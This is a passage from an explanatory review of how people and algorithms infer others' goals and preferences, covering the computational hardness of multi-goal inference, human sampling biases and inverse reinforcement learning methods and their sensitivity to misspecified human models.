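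The pruning works only if the goals were probable before the observer saw the actions. Blokpoel extends the result to any behaviour that points unambiguously to one combination, which goes too far, because finding that combination can still be hard. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has exactly one solution. The matching combination has a posterior probability of 1, but finding it still means solving the formula. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast method for formulas with a single solution would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

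Goals that the observer does not care about can also slow the inference down. A driver who signals to another that the other's lights are off is also trying to drive safely and stay on route. The other driver only needs the message, but these background goals also affect the signaller's actions, so inferring the message means summing over all combinations of them. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *Intentional communication* that having few possible messages is not enough to make this fast when there are many background goals. It is fast when there are few of both.

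People seem to infer several goals at once without much effort, so if they use anything like this model, something must keep the inference problems they face easy. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has suggested that imitation, teaching and social norms make people easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel agree that habit and ritual might limit how many goals people pursue at a time. But they know of no similar process that limits how many values each goal can take, and every known tractable case requires such a limit.

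Blokpoel's thesis draws a testable prediction from the theory. People watching figures in a maze should infer the figures' goals quickly and accurately if the figures have few simultaneous goals or if the best combination of goals is very probable. Otherwise, they should become slow or guess badly. The experiments of Baker and colleagues did not test this, because participants never had to infer several independent goals at once. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest using games in which players have to communicate without existing conventions, so that experimenters can control how many other goals the sender has. If people stayed fast and accurate on the hard cases, either the model would be wrong or some other feature of the task would be making it easy.

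### How a side goal gets lost

An observer who assumes that a person has at most two of thirty possible goals has only 466 combinations to score, instead of about a billion. But the observer must then attribute any behaviour that serves a third goal to the other two, or to chance. The following example is an inference from the models above, not a published result.

Suppose a woman walks from her office to the station every evening. The direct route takes 10 minutes, and the route past a postbox takes 12. Each minute of walking lowers her utility by 1, and sending the office post, if she has it, raises her utility by 5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a 12% chance that she walks past the postbox if she only wants to reach the station, and a 95% chance if she also has post to send. The observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that sending the post is part of her routine.

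On the first evening, she goes past the postbox on her way to the station. An observer who allows for both goals raises the probability that she is sending post to 67% after that evening and 99% after three such evenings. An observer who allows only one goal must choose between the station and the postbox. Because she ends up at the station every time, this observer chooses the station and treats each detour as a mistake. The one-goal observer gives a 12% chance of another detour on the fourth evening, while the two-goal observer gives 95%. An assistant that relied on the one-goal observer to plan her walk would send her by the direct route, and her post would not be sent.

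The one-goal observer might also estimate β from her behaviour. The value that best fits three detours in three evenings is 0, which means that she chooses her route at random, so the observer mistakes her second goal for irrationality. The maze experiments hint at the same error. The fixed-goal version matched people's ratings of the current goal best with β at 0.5. The changing-goal and subgoal versions did best with β at 2.0 and 2.5, because they could explain detours without assuming so much noise.

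Restricting the observer to one goal is a modelling error, but adding more goals slows inference and risks overfitting. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough list of subgoals can explain any path perfectly, including one that wandered by accident. Giving extra goals a low prior probability guards against this without ruling them out. If the observer had started with a probability of only 0.02 that the woman was sending post, one detour would have raised it to 0.14 and three to 0.91. Under a strict limit of one goal, the probability of the right combination stays at zero whatever she does.

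A compromise is to begin with one goal and add others when the explanation fits badly. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each version made the movements in their animations, and in every experiment the version that explained the movements best also came closest to people's judgements. They suggest that people choose what kind of goal to look for by how well it explains the movements. With thirty possible goals, trying each of the other 29 as an addition is quick. Adding one goal at a time works if the missing goal improves the fit by itself, as the post does here, but it can fail if two missing goals explain the behaviour only together.

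Another shortcut is to consider only the goals that the person's latest actions suggest. In the block-stacking model of *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, when a person stacks "i" on "nk", the model guesses that she is spelling "pink". If she then puts "t" on top of the "p", that guess becomes much less probable, since someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to do that. The model makes new guesses after every move, so it can recover from a misleading start. But it assumes that she is spelling one word, so it can't infer that she is building two, however many samples it draws.

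## How people guess what others want, and where they go wrong

People guess what others want within seconds, although the inference is NP-hard in general. In maze experiments by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, participants' average guesses were close to those of a Bayesian observer. Individual guesses are much less accurate, and their errors are evidence of how people keep the computation small.

### Deciding from a few samples

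In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from real data, such as actual baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the match appears only when many people's answers are combined. A model in which each person relies on about two samples also fits the answers, and they considered such a person quite different from a Bayesian reasoner.

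Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done* that relying on so few samples can still be the best policy. They imagine someone choosing between two options, only one of which is right. An ideal reasoner picks the more probable option. A sampler draws a few possible states of the world from the posterior and picks the option that is right in most of them. If every level of certainty is equally common, the ideal reasoner is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a sampler using three samples, 67% for one using a single sample, and 50% for a coin flip.

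Extra samples also take time. Suppose a correct choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, acting takes five seconds and each sample takes one second. Someone who draws one sample per choice earns 3.3 points a minute on average, and someone who draws three earns 3.0. With this scoring, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

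If people choose how much to think in this way, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 published studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come next. Someone who draws one sample predicts each outcome about as often as it occurs, while someone who draws many nearly always predicts the more common one. The estimated number of samples rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61), but the studies also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

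Deciding from only a few imagined outcomes is dangerous when a rare outcome is disastrous. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who samples one outcome will fail to imagine the gun firing five times in six, and someone who samples three will fail to imagine it 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that people might protect themselves by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

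Their analysis also assumes that each sample comes from the exact posterior, and computing even one such sample can take a long time. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij show that a few samples are enough for a related task only under specific conditions, such as small treewidth.

### How stopping early biases a judgement

A more realistic sampler moves from one hypothesis to another, so its early samples depend on where it started. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) propose in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people come up with hypotheses this way and judge only the ones that come to mind.

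Suppose an observer wants to know how likely it is that a colleague wants a hot drink. Tea has a probability of 50%, cocoa 1%, and seven cold drinks 7% each, so the right answer is 51%. The observer can compare any two drinks but cannot survey them all, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one drink in mind and count it.
2. Think of one of the other eight drinks at random.
3. Switch to the new drink if it is at least as probable as the current one. Otherwise, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. For a switch from tea to a cold drink, that is 7/50, or 14%.
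4. Count whichever drink is now in mind, and go back to step 2.

The observer's answer is the fraction of counts for hot drinks. With enough counts, this fraction approaches 51% wherever the observer starts, but with only ten, it depends on the starting point.

If someone asks, "Does she want tea or some other hot drink?", the observer starts with tea and tends to stay there, because most attempts to switch fail. The average answer is 69%. If the question mentions cocoa instead, the observer leaves cocoa immediately, because every other drink is more probable. Seven of the eight alternatives are cold, so the average answer is 42%. After 100 counts, the two averages are 53% and 50%.

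Dasgupta and colleagues tested for this pattern with a guessing game. A friend names one object in a scene, such as a pillow, and the player estimates the probability that the scene also contains, say, something beginning with A. Some questions included likely examples (an armchair, an alarm clock or an apple), some included unlikely ones (an arch, an airplane or artichokes), and some included none.

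| Participants | Conditions | Did likely examples raise estimates? | Did unlikely examples lower them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 seconds to answer | Yes | Yes |
| 180 | The same examples, likely beside one object and unlikely beside another | No | Yes |
| 62 | 5 seconds to answer | Yes | Yes |
| 69 | Remembering three digits while answering | Yes | Yes |

The lowering effect is the stronger evidence for this kind of sampler, because if people simply added up the examples that came to mind, mentioning an extra one could never reduce the total.

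The theory also predicts that both effects grow when people have less time or attention, but the results are mixed. In the five-second experiment, faster answers showed a larger effect of likely examples, but not of unlikely ones. Having to remember digits increased only the effect of unlikely examples.

Early stopping can also explain anchoring, where people's numerical estimates stay close to the first number they considered. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) showed that when time is valuable, the best policy may be to stop while the samples are still biased towards the starting value. In two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), people moved further from the starting number when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for taking time was higher.

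### Starting from one's own view

People's own views are the most available starting point for judging what someone else thinks. Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people start there and adjust in small jumps, stopping at the first estimate that seems plausible.

In their first study, 70 students read about events in a man's life and then heard an ambiguous message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one story, he recommends a comedian as "hilarious". In half the stories he had hated the show, so the message was sarcastic, and in the other half he had loved it. Some students judged what he meant, and others judged how the friend, who knew none of this, would take it.

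On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged his meaning averaged 0.61 after the negative stories and −0.52 after the positive ones, a gap of 1.13. The gap in predictions about the friend was 0.61, but it should have been zero because the friend would hear the same message either way. The students had corrected for only about half of the effect of their private knowledge.

A second study, with 96 students, varied the time available. This table gives the percentage of messages that students expected the friend to hear as sarcastic:

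| Time to answer | After negative stories | After positive stories |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 seconds | 66% | 28% |
| As long as they liked | 50% | 45% |

The difference in the unhurried group was too small to distinguish from chance. Hurried students also took longer to predict that the friend would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than to predict that the friend would agree (820 milliseconds), as expected if predicting disagreement takes more adjustment.

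Offering a cash prize for accuracy also improved people's guesses. Epley and colleagues gave 61 people Coke and Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell the two apart. The average guess was 64.8%, but it fell to 54.4% among people competing for a $50 prize. In an earlier test, 50% of uninformed tasters had correctly told the drinks apart.

This bias nearly disappears when people have time and incentives, so it looks like a computational error. People already know that the friend has not heard the story, and they only need to reason further from that knowledge.

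### Character and situation

Observers also tend to explain behaviour by a person's character or opinions even when the situation would explain it equally well. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real opinions on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the pro-Castro essays and 17.4 for the anti-Castro ones. When readers knew that someone else had assigned the side, the estimates were still 44.1 and 22.9.

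If everyone writes whatever they are assigned, a reader can't infer a writer's views from the side an essay takes. But Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul argued in 2015 that inferring them can be rational for a reader who doesn't know how strongly the situation pressures people to comply. Suppose half of all students support Castro, and a reader believes that all of his supporters but only half of his opponents would agree to write in his favour. By Bayes' rule, the writer of an assigned pro-Castro essay then has a 67% probability of supporting him.

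This justifies the reasoning but not necessarily the conclusion. If only one opponent in twenty would really refuse, the correct probability is 51%. In that case the reader has made a modelling error. Thinking for longer would not correct it, but better information about how often people comply would help.

### Costs and hesitation

People are good at using the effort behind a choice to judge what someone wants. A woman who takes the tea beside her when the coffee is upstairs may still prefer coffee, but if she climbs the stairs for coffee, she must want it enough to justify the climb. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this a "naïve utility calculus". Observers assume that people weigh the rewards of an action against its drawbacks, and use that assumption to infer preferences from behavior.

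*Children's Understanding of the Costs and Rewards Underlying Rational Action* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2015) reports four experiments with 96 five- and six-year-olds. The children could infer from characters' choices which one was less able to do something when they knew what the characters liked, and they could infer what the characters liked when they knew what the characters could do.

The time someone takes to choose is also evidence about their preferences. *A Rational Model of People's Inferences about Others' Preferences Based on Response Times* (Vael Gates and colleagues, 2021) starts from a standard model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it favours one option strongly enough. This tends to happen sooner when the options differ more in value. With one set of parameters, a person with a strong preference picks the better option 98% of the time, while a nearly indifferent person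 picks it 55% of the time and takes twice as long on average.

Gates and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to infer preferences from both choices and decision times. As their model predicted, participants inferred stronger preferences from faster choices and used this to predict choices between new pairs of items. They also considered whether the person choosing was being cautious or careless.

For two options, the accumulation model gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann formula. But an observer who applies that formula to choices alone ignores the evidence in how long each choice took.

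### Norms that make people easier to read

Mindshaping is Zawidzki's name for the idea that a shared culture makes people easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel tested this idea by matching culture's possible effects to features of the model in which a person may have several goals.

| Cultural process | What it might reduce |
|---|---|
| Ritual | The number of actions to interpret |
| A shared stock of behaviours | The number of actions available at any moment |
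| Habit and custom | The number of goals a person has at once |
| Teaching, norms and imitation | The ambiguity of behaviour |
| None known | The number of values each goal can take |

The inference is hard even when there are few actions to interpret, few available actions and few simultaneous goals. Every known fast case also needs the limit in the last row. People with similar minds may still not meet that limit, because they could share an enormous set of possible goals.

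An observer who uses the setting to limit the possible goals still has to work out which goals are relevant there, even at a ticket counter, where few make sense. Zeppi and Blokpoel note that selecting what is relevant is itself a notoriously hard problem.

Norms can also hide preferences. If custom requires every guest to praise the cook, an observer can easily predict the praise but can't tell from it who enjoyed the meal.

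### Whether people are "approximately Bayesian"

Sampling theorists often describe the mind as approximating Bayesian inference. Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that this misuses the word "approximating". A physicist who approximates an orbit intends to save effort and uses a method known to come close to the right answer under stated conditions. Levy holds that an approximation usually needs either this intent or this known accuracy, and that the mental processes in these models usually have neither.

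Levy's main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model simulates the fall only once or a few times, far fewer than a physicist would accept. People in such experiments also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is impossible under Bayesian beliefs. For example, they judge it more likely that the tower will fall and the red blocks will land in front than that the tower will fall at all. Statisticians may call an algorithm an approximation because they run it thousands of times, but he points out that this doesn't justify the label for a mind that runs it once.

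Defenders of sampling can reply that exact inference is the wrong standard for a mind with limited time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) proposed in *Resource-rational analysis* that a mind be judged by how well it uses its limited resources, given its goals. Lieder (2020) argues that anchoring is a rational use of time by this standard. Levy accepts that this may be a useful way to study the mind, but says it changes the question from whether people's beliefs fit the evidence to whether their thinking serves their goals.

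Both sides can be right, because a few samples can be enough to choose well but still give very poor probability estimates. Someone who draws one sample is right 67% of the time in the two-option problem, compared with 75% for the ideal reasoner. But if they estimated the probabilities from that sample alone, they would give one option a probability of 1 and the other 0.

The poor probability estimates start to matter when the person could ask a question. Someone who treats a single sample as certain sees no reason to ask, like the assistant in the kitchen example that kept only a point estimate.

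## Inverse reinforcement learning: mistakes read as preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function to recorded behaviour, using a machine's ability to draw millions of samples where a person draws one or two. Some of its algorithms are fast enough to run on a city's road network. But most of them assume that people choose well apart from random slips, so when someone keeps making the same mistake, the algorithms infer that the person wants the result.

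### Planning again for every guess

Ramachandran and Amir approximate the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It wanders among the possible reward functions and spends more time at the more probable ones:

1. Pick a reward function at random and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function, in which the rewards differ slightly.
3. Compute the Q-values that the current policy would have under the new rewards.
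4. If some action now beats the one the policy chooses, plan again, starting from the old policy.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. Always move to a more probable one, and sometimes to a less probable one, as in the hot-drink example. Go back to step 2.

The comparison in step 5 needs only a ratio, so P(D) cancels. But it also needs Q-values, which depend on everything the person could do afterwards. A higher reward in one place can change the best route from everywhere else, so in principle every guess means solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk saves work because a small change in the rewards usually changes the best policy little or not at all. It still has to compute a Q-value for every action in every state at every step, which is impossible with a billion states.

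Ramachandran and Amir proved that, if all reward functions are equally probable beforehand, the number of steps needed for any given accuracy grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this is no real restriction, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But under the Boltzmann formula, smaller rewards make behaviour more random, and raising β to compensate would make the proof's bound grow exponentially.

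A later method, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoids planning by sampling Q-values and calculating rewards from them. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of whatever follows, so calculating it takes only a subtraction. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk in the paper's tests.

### Learning from taxi drivers

The maximum-entropy method keeps a point estimate instead of a posterior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each path a driver could take by a list of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. A path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Of the many probability distributions that match the drivers' average features, this one has the greatest entropy,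 so it favours no path more than the match requires.

The algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted features match the observed ones. If drivers average two hard left turns per trip and the current weights predict three, it lowers the weight on hard left turns. Each adjustment requires the expected features over all possible paths. There are far too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes these averages in two sweeps. The first runs backwards from the destination, much like value iteration, to find the probability of each turn. The second runs forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road. This method therefore also solves a planning problem each time it adjusts the weights.

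Ziebart and colleagues applied it to 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They made several simplifications:

- They learned one set of weights for all the drivers.
- They compared each route with a limited set of reasonably good paths, not with every possible path.
- They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

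On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and applying the Boltzmann formula separately at each turn gave 77%.

When actions have uncertain results, computing the exact path probabilities is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation, which can also distort the inferred preferences. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes, and another takes 8 or 12 with equal probability. A driver who loses 1 unit of reward per minute should be indifferent, but the approximation gives a 79% chance of taking the variable road, because the exponential gives the 8-minute trip far more weight than the 12-minute one. If drivers split evenly, the algorithm would infer that they like something else about the steady road. The Pittsburgh map avoided this problem because it treated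 every turn as certain to succeed. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, removes the distortion.

### More data and a surer wrong answer

Suppose a woman wants salad for lunch but takes the doughnut 7 times in 10. An observer uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and considers two equally likely hypotheses, that she values the doughnut 1 more than the salad or the reverse. She would take the doughnut with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each doughnut she takes therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers the doughnut by 0.73/0.27, which is e, and each salad divides them by e.

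After seven doughnuts and three salads, the odds are e^4, or about 55 to 1, that she prefers doughnuts. After 100 lunches in the same proportion, they are e^40, or about 2 × 10^17 to 1. The inference is exact, so the error comes from the model. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis best predicts the behaviour, and neither hypothesis allows for someone who wants one thing and usually takes another.

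Estimating β along with her preferences slows the error but doesn't correct it. If β can't be negative, the salad hypothesis fits best at β = 0, which means she chooses at random. The doughnut hypothesis, with its own best β, still fits 2.3 times better after 10 lunches and about 3,700 times better after 100.

The doughnut hypothesis predicts tomorrow's lunch well, but it fails when an assistant uses it to order for her. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

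### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model mistakes as the result of specific weaknesses instead of random slips. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 now, so $100 today is more attractive. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, compared with $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

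This can explain the doughnuts. Suppose a doughnut is worth 3 when she eats it and −2 an hour later, while salad is worth nothing at first and 2 an hour later. Salad is better by 1 in total. If she halves the value of anything an hour away, the doughnut feels worth 2 and the salad 1, so with β = 1 she takes the doughnut 73% of the time. An observer who considers this hypothesis can't distinguish her from a true doughnut lover by watching her at the counter, because both choose the same way there. Advance orders can distinguish them, because three hours ahead the doughnut feels worth 0.35 to her and the salad 0.40, so she leans towards salad.

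Evans and colleagues also distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their own temptation, from sophisticated ones, who do. A naive person sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, while a sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Their program infers preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. Exact inference is feasible because the map is small and each quantity can take only certain values. In one test, a figure bought doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the café on another. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the figure preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree. A separate experiment gives clearer support.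 In it, 120 people who had already seen the figure go to the café on two earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation for both the doughnut stop and the detour.

Allowing for more weaknesses also allows more explanations of the same choice. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, the figure may have taken that route because it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. When participants had no earlier trips to judge from, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

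### Why simplicity does not separate wants from flaws

The doughnut example has another solution if β can be negative. A person who values salad 0.85 more than doughnuts and has β = −1 takes the doughnut 70% of the time. So does a person who values doughnuts 0.85 more than salad and has β = 1. Observing more lunches can't distinguish the first person, who usually picks the option they value less, from the second, who usually picks the one they value more.

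Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume the observer already knows the person's entire policy, so further observation can't help. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The trivial example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

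Someone who always takes the doughnut therefore fits all of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Health, and some pleasure | Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what they do, for its own sake | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always takes the least rewarding action |

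When many explanations fit, the usual way to choose is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last three descriptions in the table need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

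A preference for simplicity also fails to rule out the exact opposite of the true reward function. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the correct planner is changed to reverse the signs back before planning, the behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. If the reversal adds or removes at most 10 bits, and each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, no amount of observed behaviour can push the odds between the two explanations above 1,024 to 1.

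These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the trivial ones. They reason that a description of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

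The theorem still applies if we ask people about their preferences, because their answers are also behaviour. Using those answers as evidence requires an assumption about how people report what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People regularly judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

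The strangest explanations are easy to rule out. Requiring β to be positive, for example, excludes people who always aim for the worst option. The observer who gave odds of 55 to 1 for the doughnut had already assumed this, so it isn't enough to separate temptation from taste. A useful assumption has to do that too, and the more specific it becomes, the more people it will misdescribe.

### How wrong a human model can be

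No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result where it does and one where the reward error can be large. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

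Their negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within the limit but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. A narrow spike at one steering angle barely affects the overall divergence, but it completely changes what that observation implies about the reward function. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the person's biases would have to coincide with the actions the observer recorded.

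The positive result bounds the expected squared error in the reward at 2/c times the average divergence. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition. But in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

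The doughnut example is consistent with this bound, which does not guarantee accuracy when the human model is this wrong. The Boltzmann formula gives a salad lover a 27% chance of taking the doughnut, but she takes it 70% of the time, a divergence of 0.40. If she took it 30% of the time, the divergence would be 0.002.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object to the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues because multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing which policies the reward function favours, while two reward functions can be very close and rank all policies in opposite orders.

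An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could only classify two reward functions as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate now use a distance from 0 to 1. To compute it, they remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale both reward functions to the same size and measure how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate call a model of human behaviour robust to a given error if every reward function inferred with it from the resulting behaviour lies within a chosen distance of the true one.

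Much of the disagreement arises when people seem nearly indifferent. Someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time appears to like it very slightly more, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time appears to like it very slightly less. The squared distance between those two conclusions is tiny, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum, because the order has reversed. The reversal does little harm if the person really is indifferent. But a distracted person with strong preferences could produce the same figures, and then the reversal matters a great deal.

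Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they do not show that log-concavity usually holds. So the bound supports improving human models step by step, but an engineer cannot rely on it without checking log-concavity for the specific people and task.

### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can also reveal more than perfect choices do, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes to expect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known reward functions and specific biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. They created each bias by changing one part of the calculation behind value iteration, such as how far ahead the person looks. In small environments they applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any errors came from the behaviour or the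 human model, not from limited computing power.

Chan and colleagues also ran a simulated driving test, which was too complex for exact inference, so they estimated the posterior from samples. A driver merges into traffic, and an observer tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if the reward function gives speed enough weight. The observer typically gave the right reward function a probability of 0.25 when the driver was far-sighted, which is no better than guessing, and 0.50 when the driver was short-sighted.

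Random slips can help for a similar reason. A perfect chooser who likes tea more than coffee always takes tea, whether the difference is 1 or 10. With β = 1, a noisy chooser takes tea 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time if it is 10, so how often they take tea shows how strong the preference is.

Chan and colleagues compared rational behaviour with the best setting of each bias across 20 small random environments. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. Because the comparison used the best settings, it does not show that people's actual biases help.

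Using the wrong human model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the observer treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the doughnut example, the probability the observer gives the truth likewise falls from 0.5 to 0.02 over ten lunches.

In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random slips. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming none. This is some evidence that modest assumptions may be enough, although each simulated person had only one bias and real people have many at once.

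### People who plan a few steps at a time

Planning takes effort for everyone, which is one source of bias. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* models a person who looks ahead for a limited time, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. Each round of planning has a random budget, averaging about 38 situations in the paper's main tests. The search tends to follow promising routes, with some randomness. Such a person can walk past a key, find a locked door and have to turn back.

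The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, maintains a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan:

1. Give each guess a goal drawn from the prior.
2. When the person acts, check whether each guess's plan already covers this moment, and extend only the plans that have run out.
3. Give more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. The algorithm can also try new goals or revise old plans, in case it has dropped the right one.

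Assuming that people make short plans is therefore more realistic, and it also takes less computation because the observer never needs a complete plan for every goal.

The paper compares this method with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that use the Boltzmann formula. One has limited planning time, while the other is given the person's whole path in advance and concentrates its planning along that path. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first when the person was three quarters of the way through.

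| Task | Possible goals | Short plans | Boltzmann, limited planning | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the two tasks where the limited Boltzmann version did no better than chance, it failed mainly because its planning had not converged. When it could plan along the right path, it ranked the right goal first slightly more often than the short-plan method did, but in practice it is impossible to know that path in advance. On the server task, the short-plan method took an average of 28 seconds per observed step, compared with 1,069 for the limited Boltzmann version.

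A modelling error remains even when planning is good enough. On the last three tasks, the Boltzmann version that knew the path gave the right goal a probability of 0.42 to 0.53 at the same stage, compared with 0.61 to 0.90 for the short-plan method. Its judgements also correlated less with the average guesses of eight people across ten paths in the gem maze (0.51, compared with 0.89 for the short-plan method).

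The accuracy tests gave the short-plan method an advantage, because its own model of people generated the imperfect paths. When five people played instead, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task.

Permanent failures show most clearly how a mistake can look like a preference. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched a character that wants a red gem behind two locked doors. The character uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and can then never reach the gem. Observers recognised at once that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key, because someone who had planned properly for the red gem would not have wasted the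 key.

Alanqary and colleagues extended the short-plan model with accidental actions and, in the spelling task, with temporary confusion about the goal, such as building "paer" instead of "pear". In the gem maze, the extended model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87. It matched those judgements slightly less well than simpler models did when the figure only took a few false steps, but much better when the plan itself was bad. Both papers give the observer a short list of possible goals, so neither addresses the difficulty of inferring many goals at once.

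### People who are still learning

A person trying out films or foods makes fewer mistakes with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed each one. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

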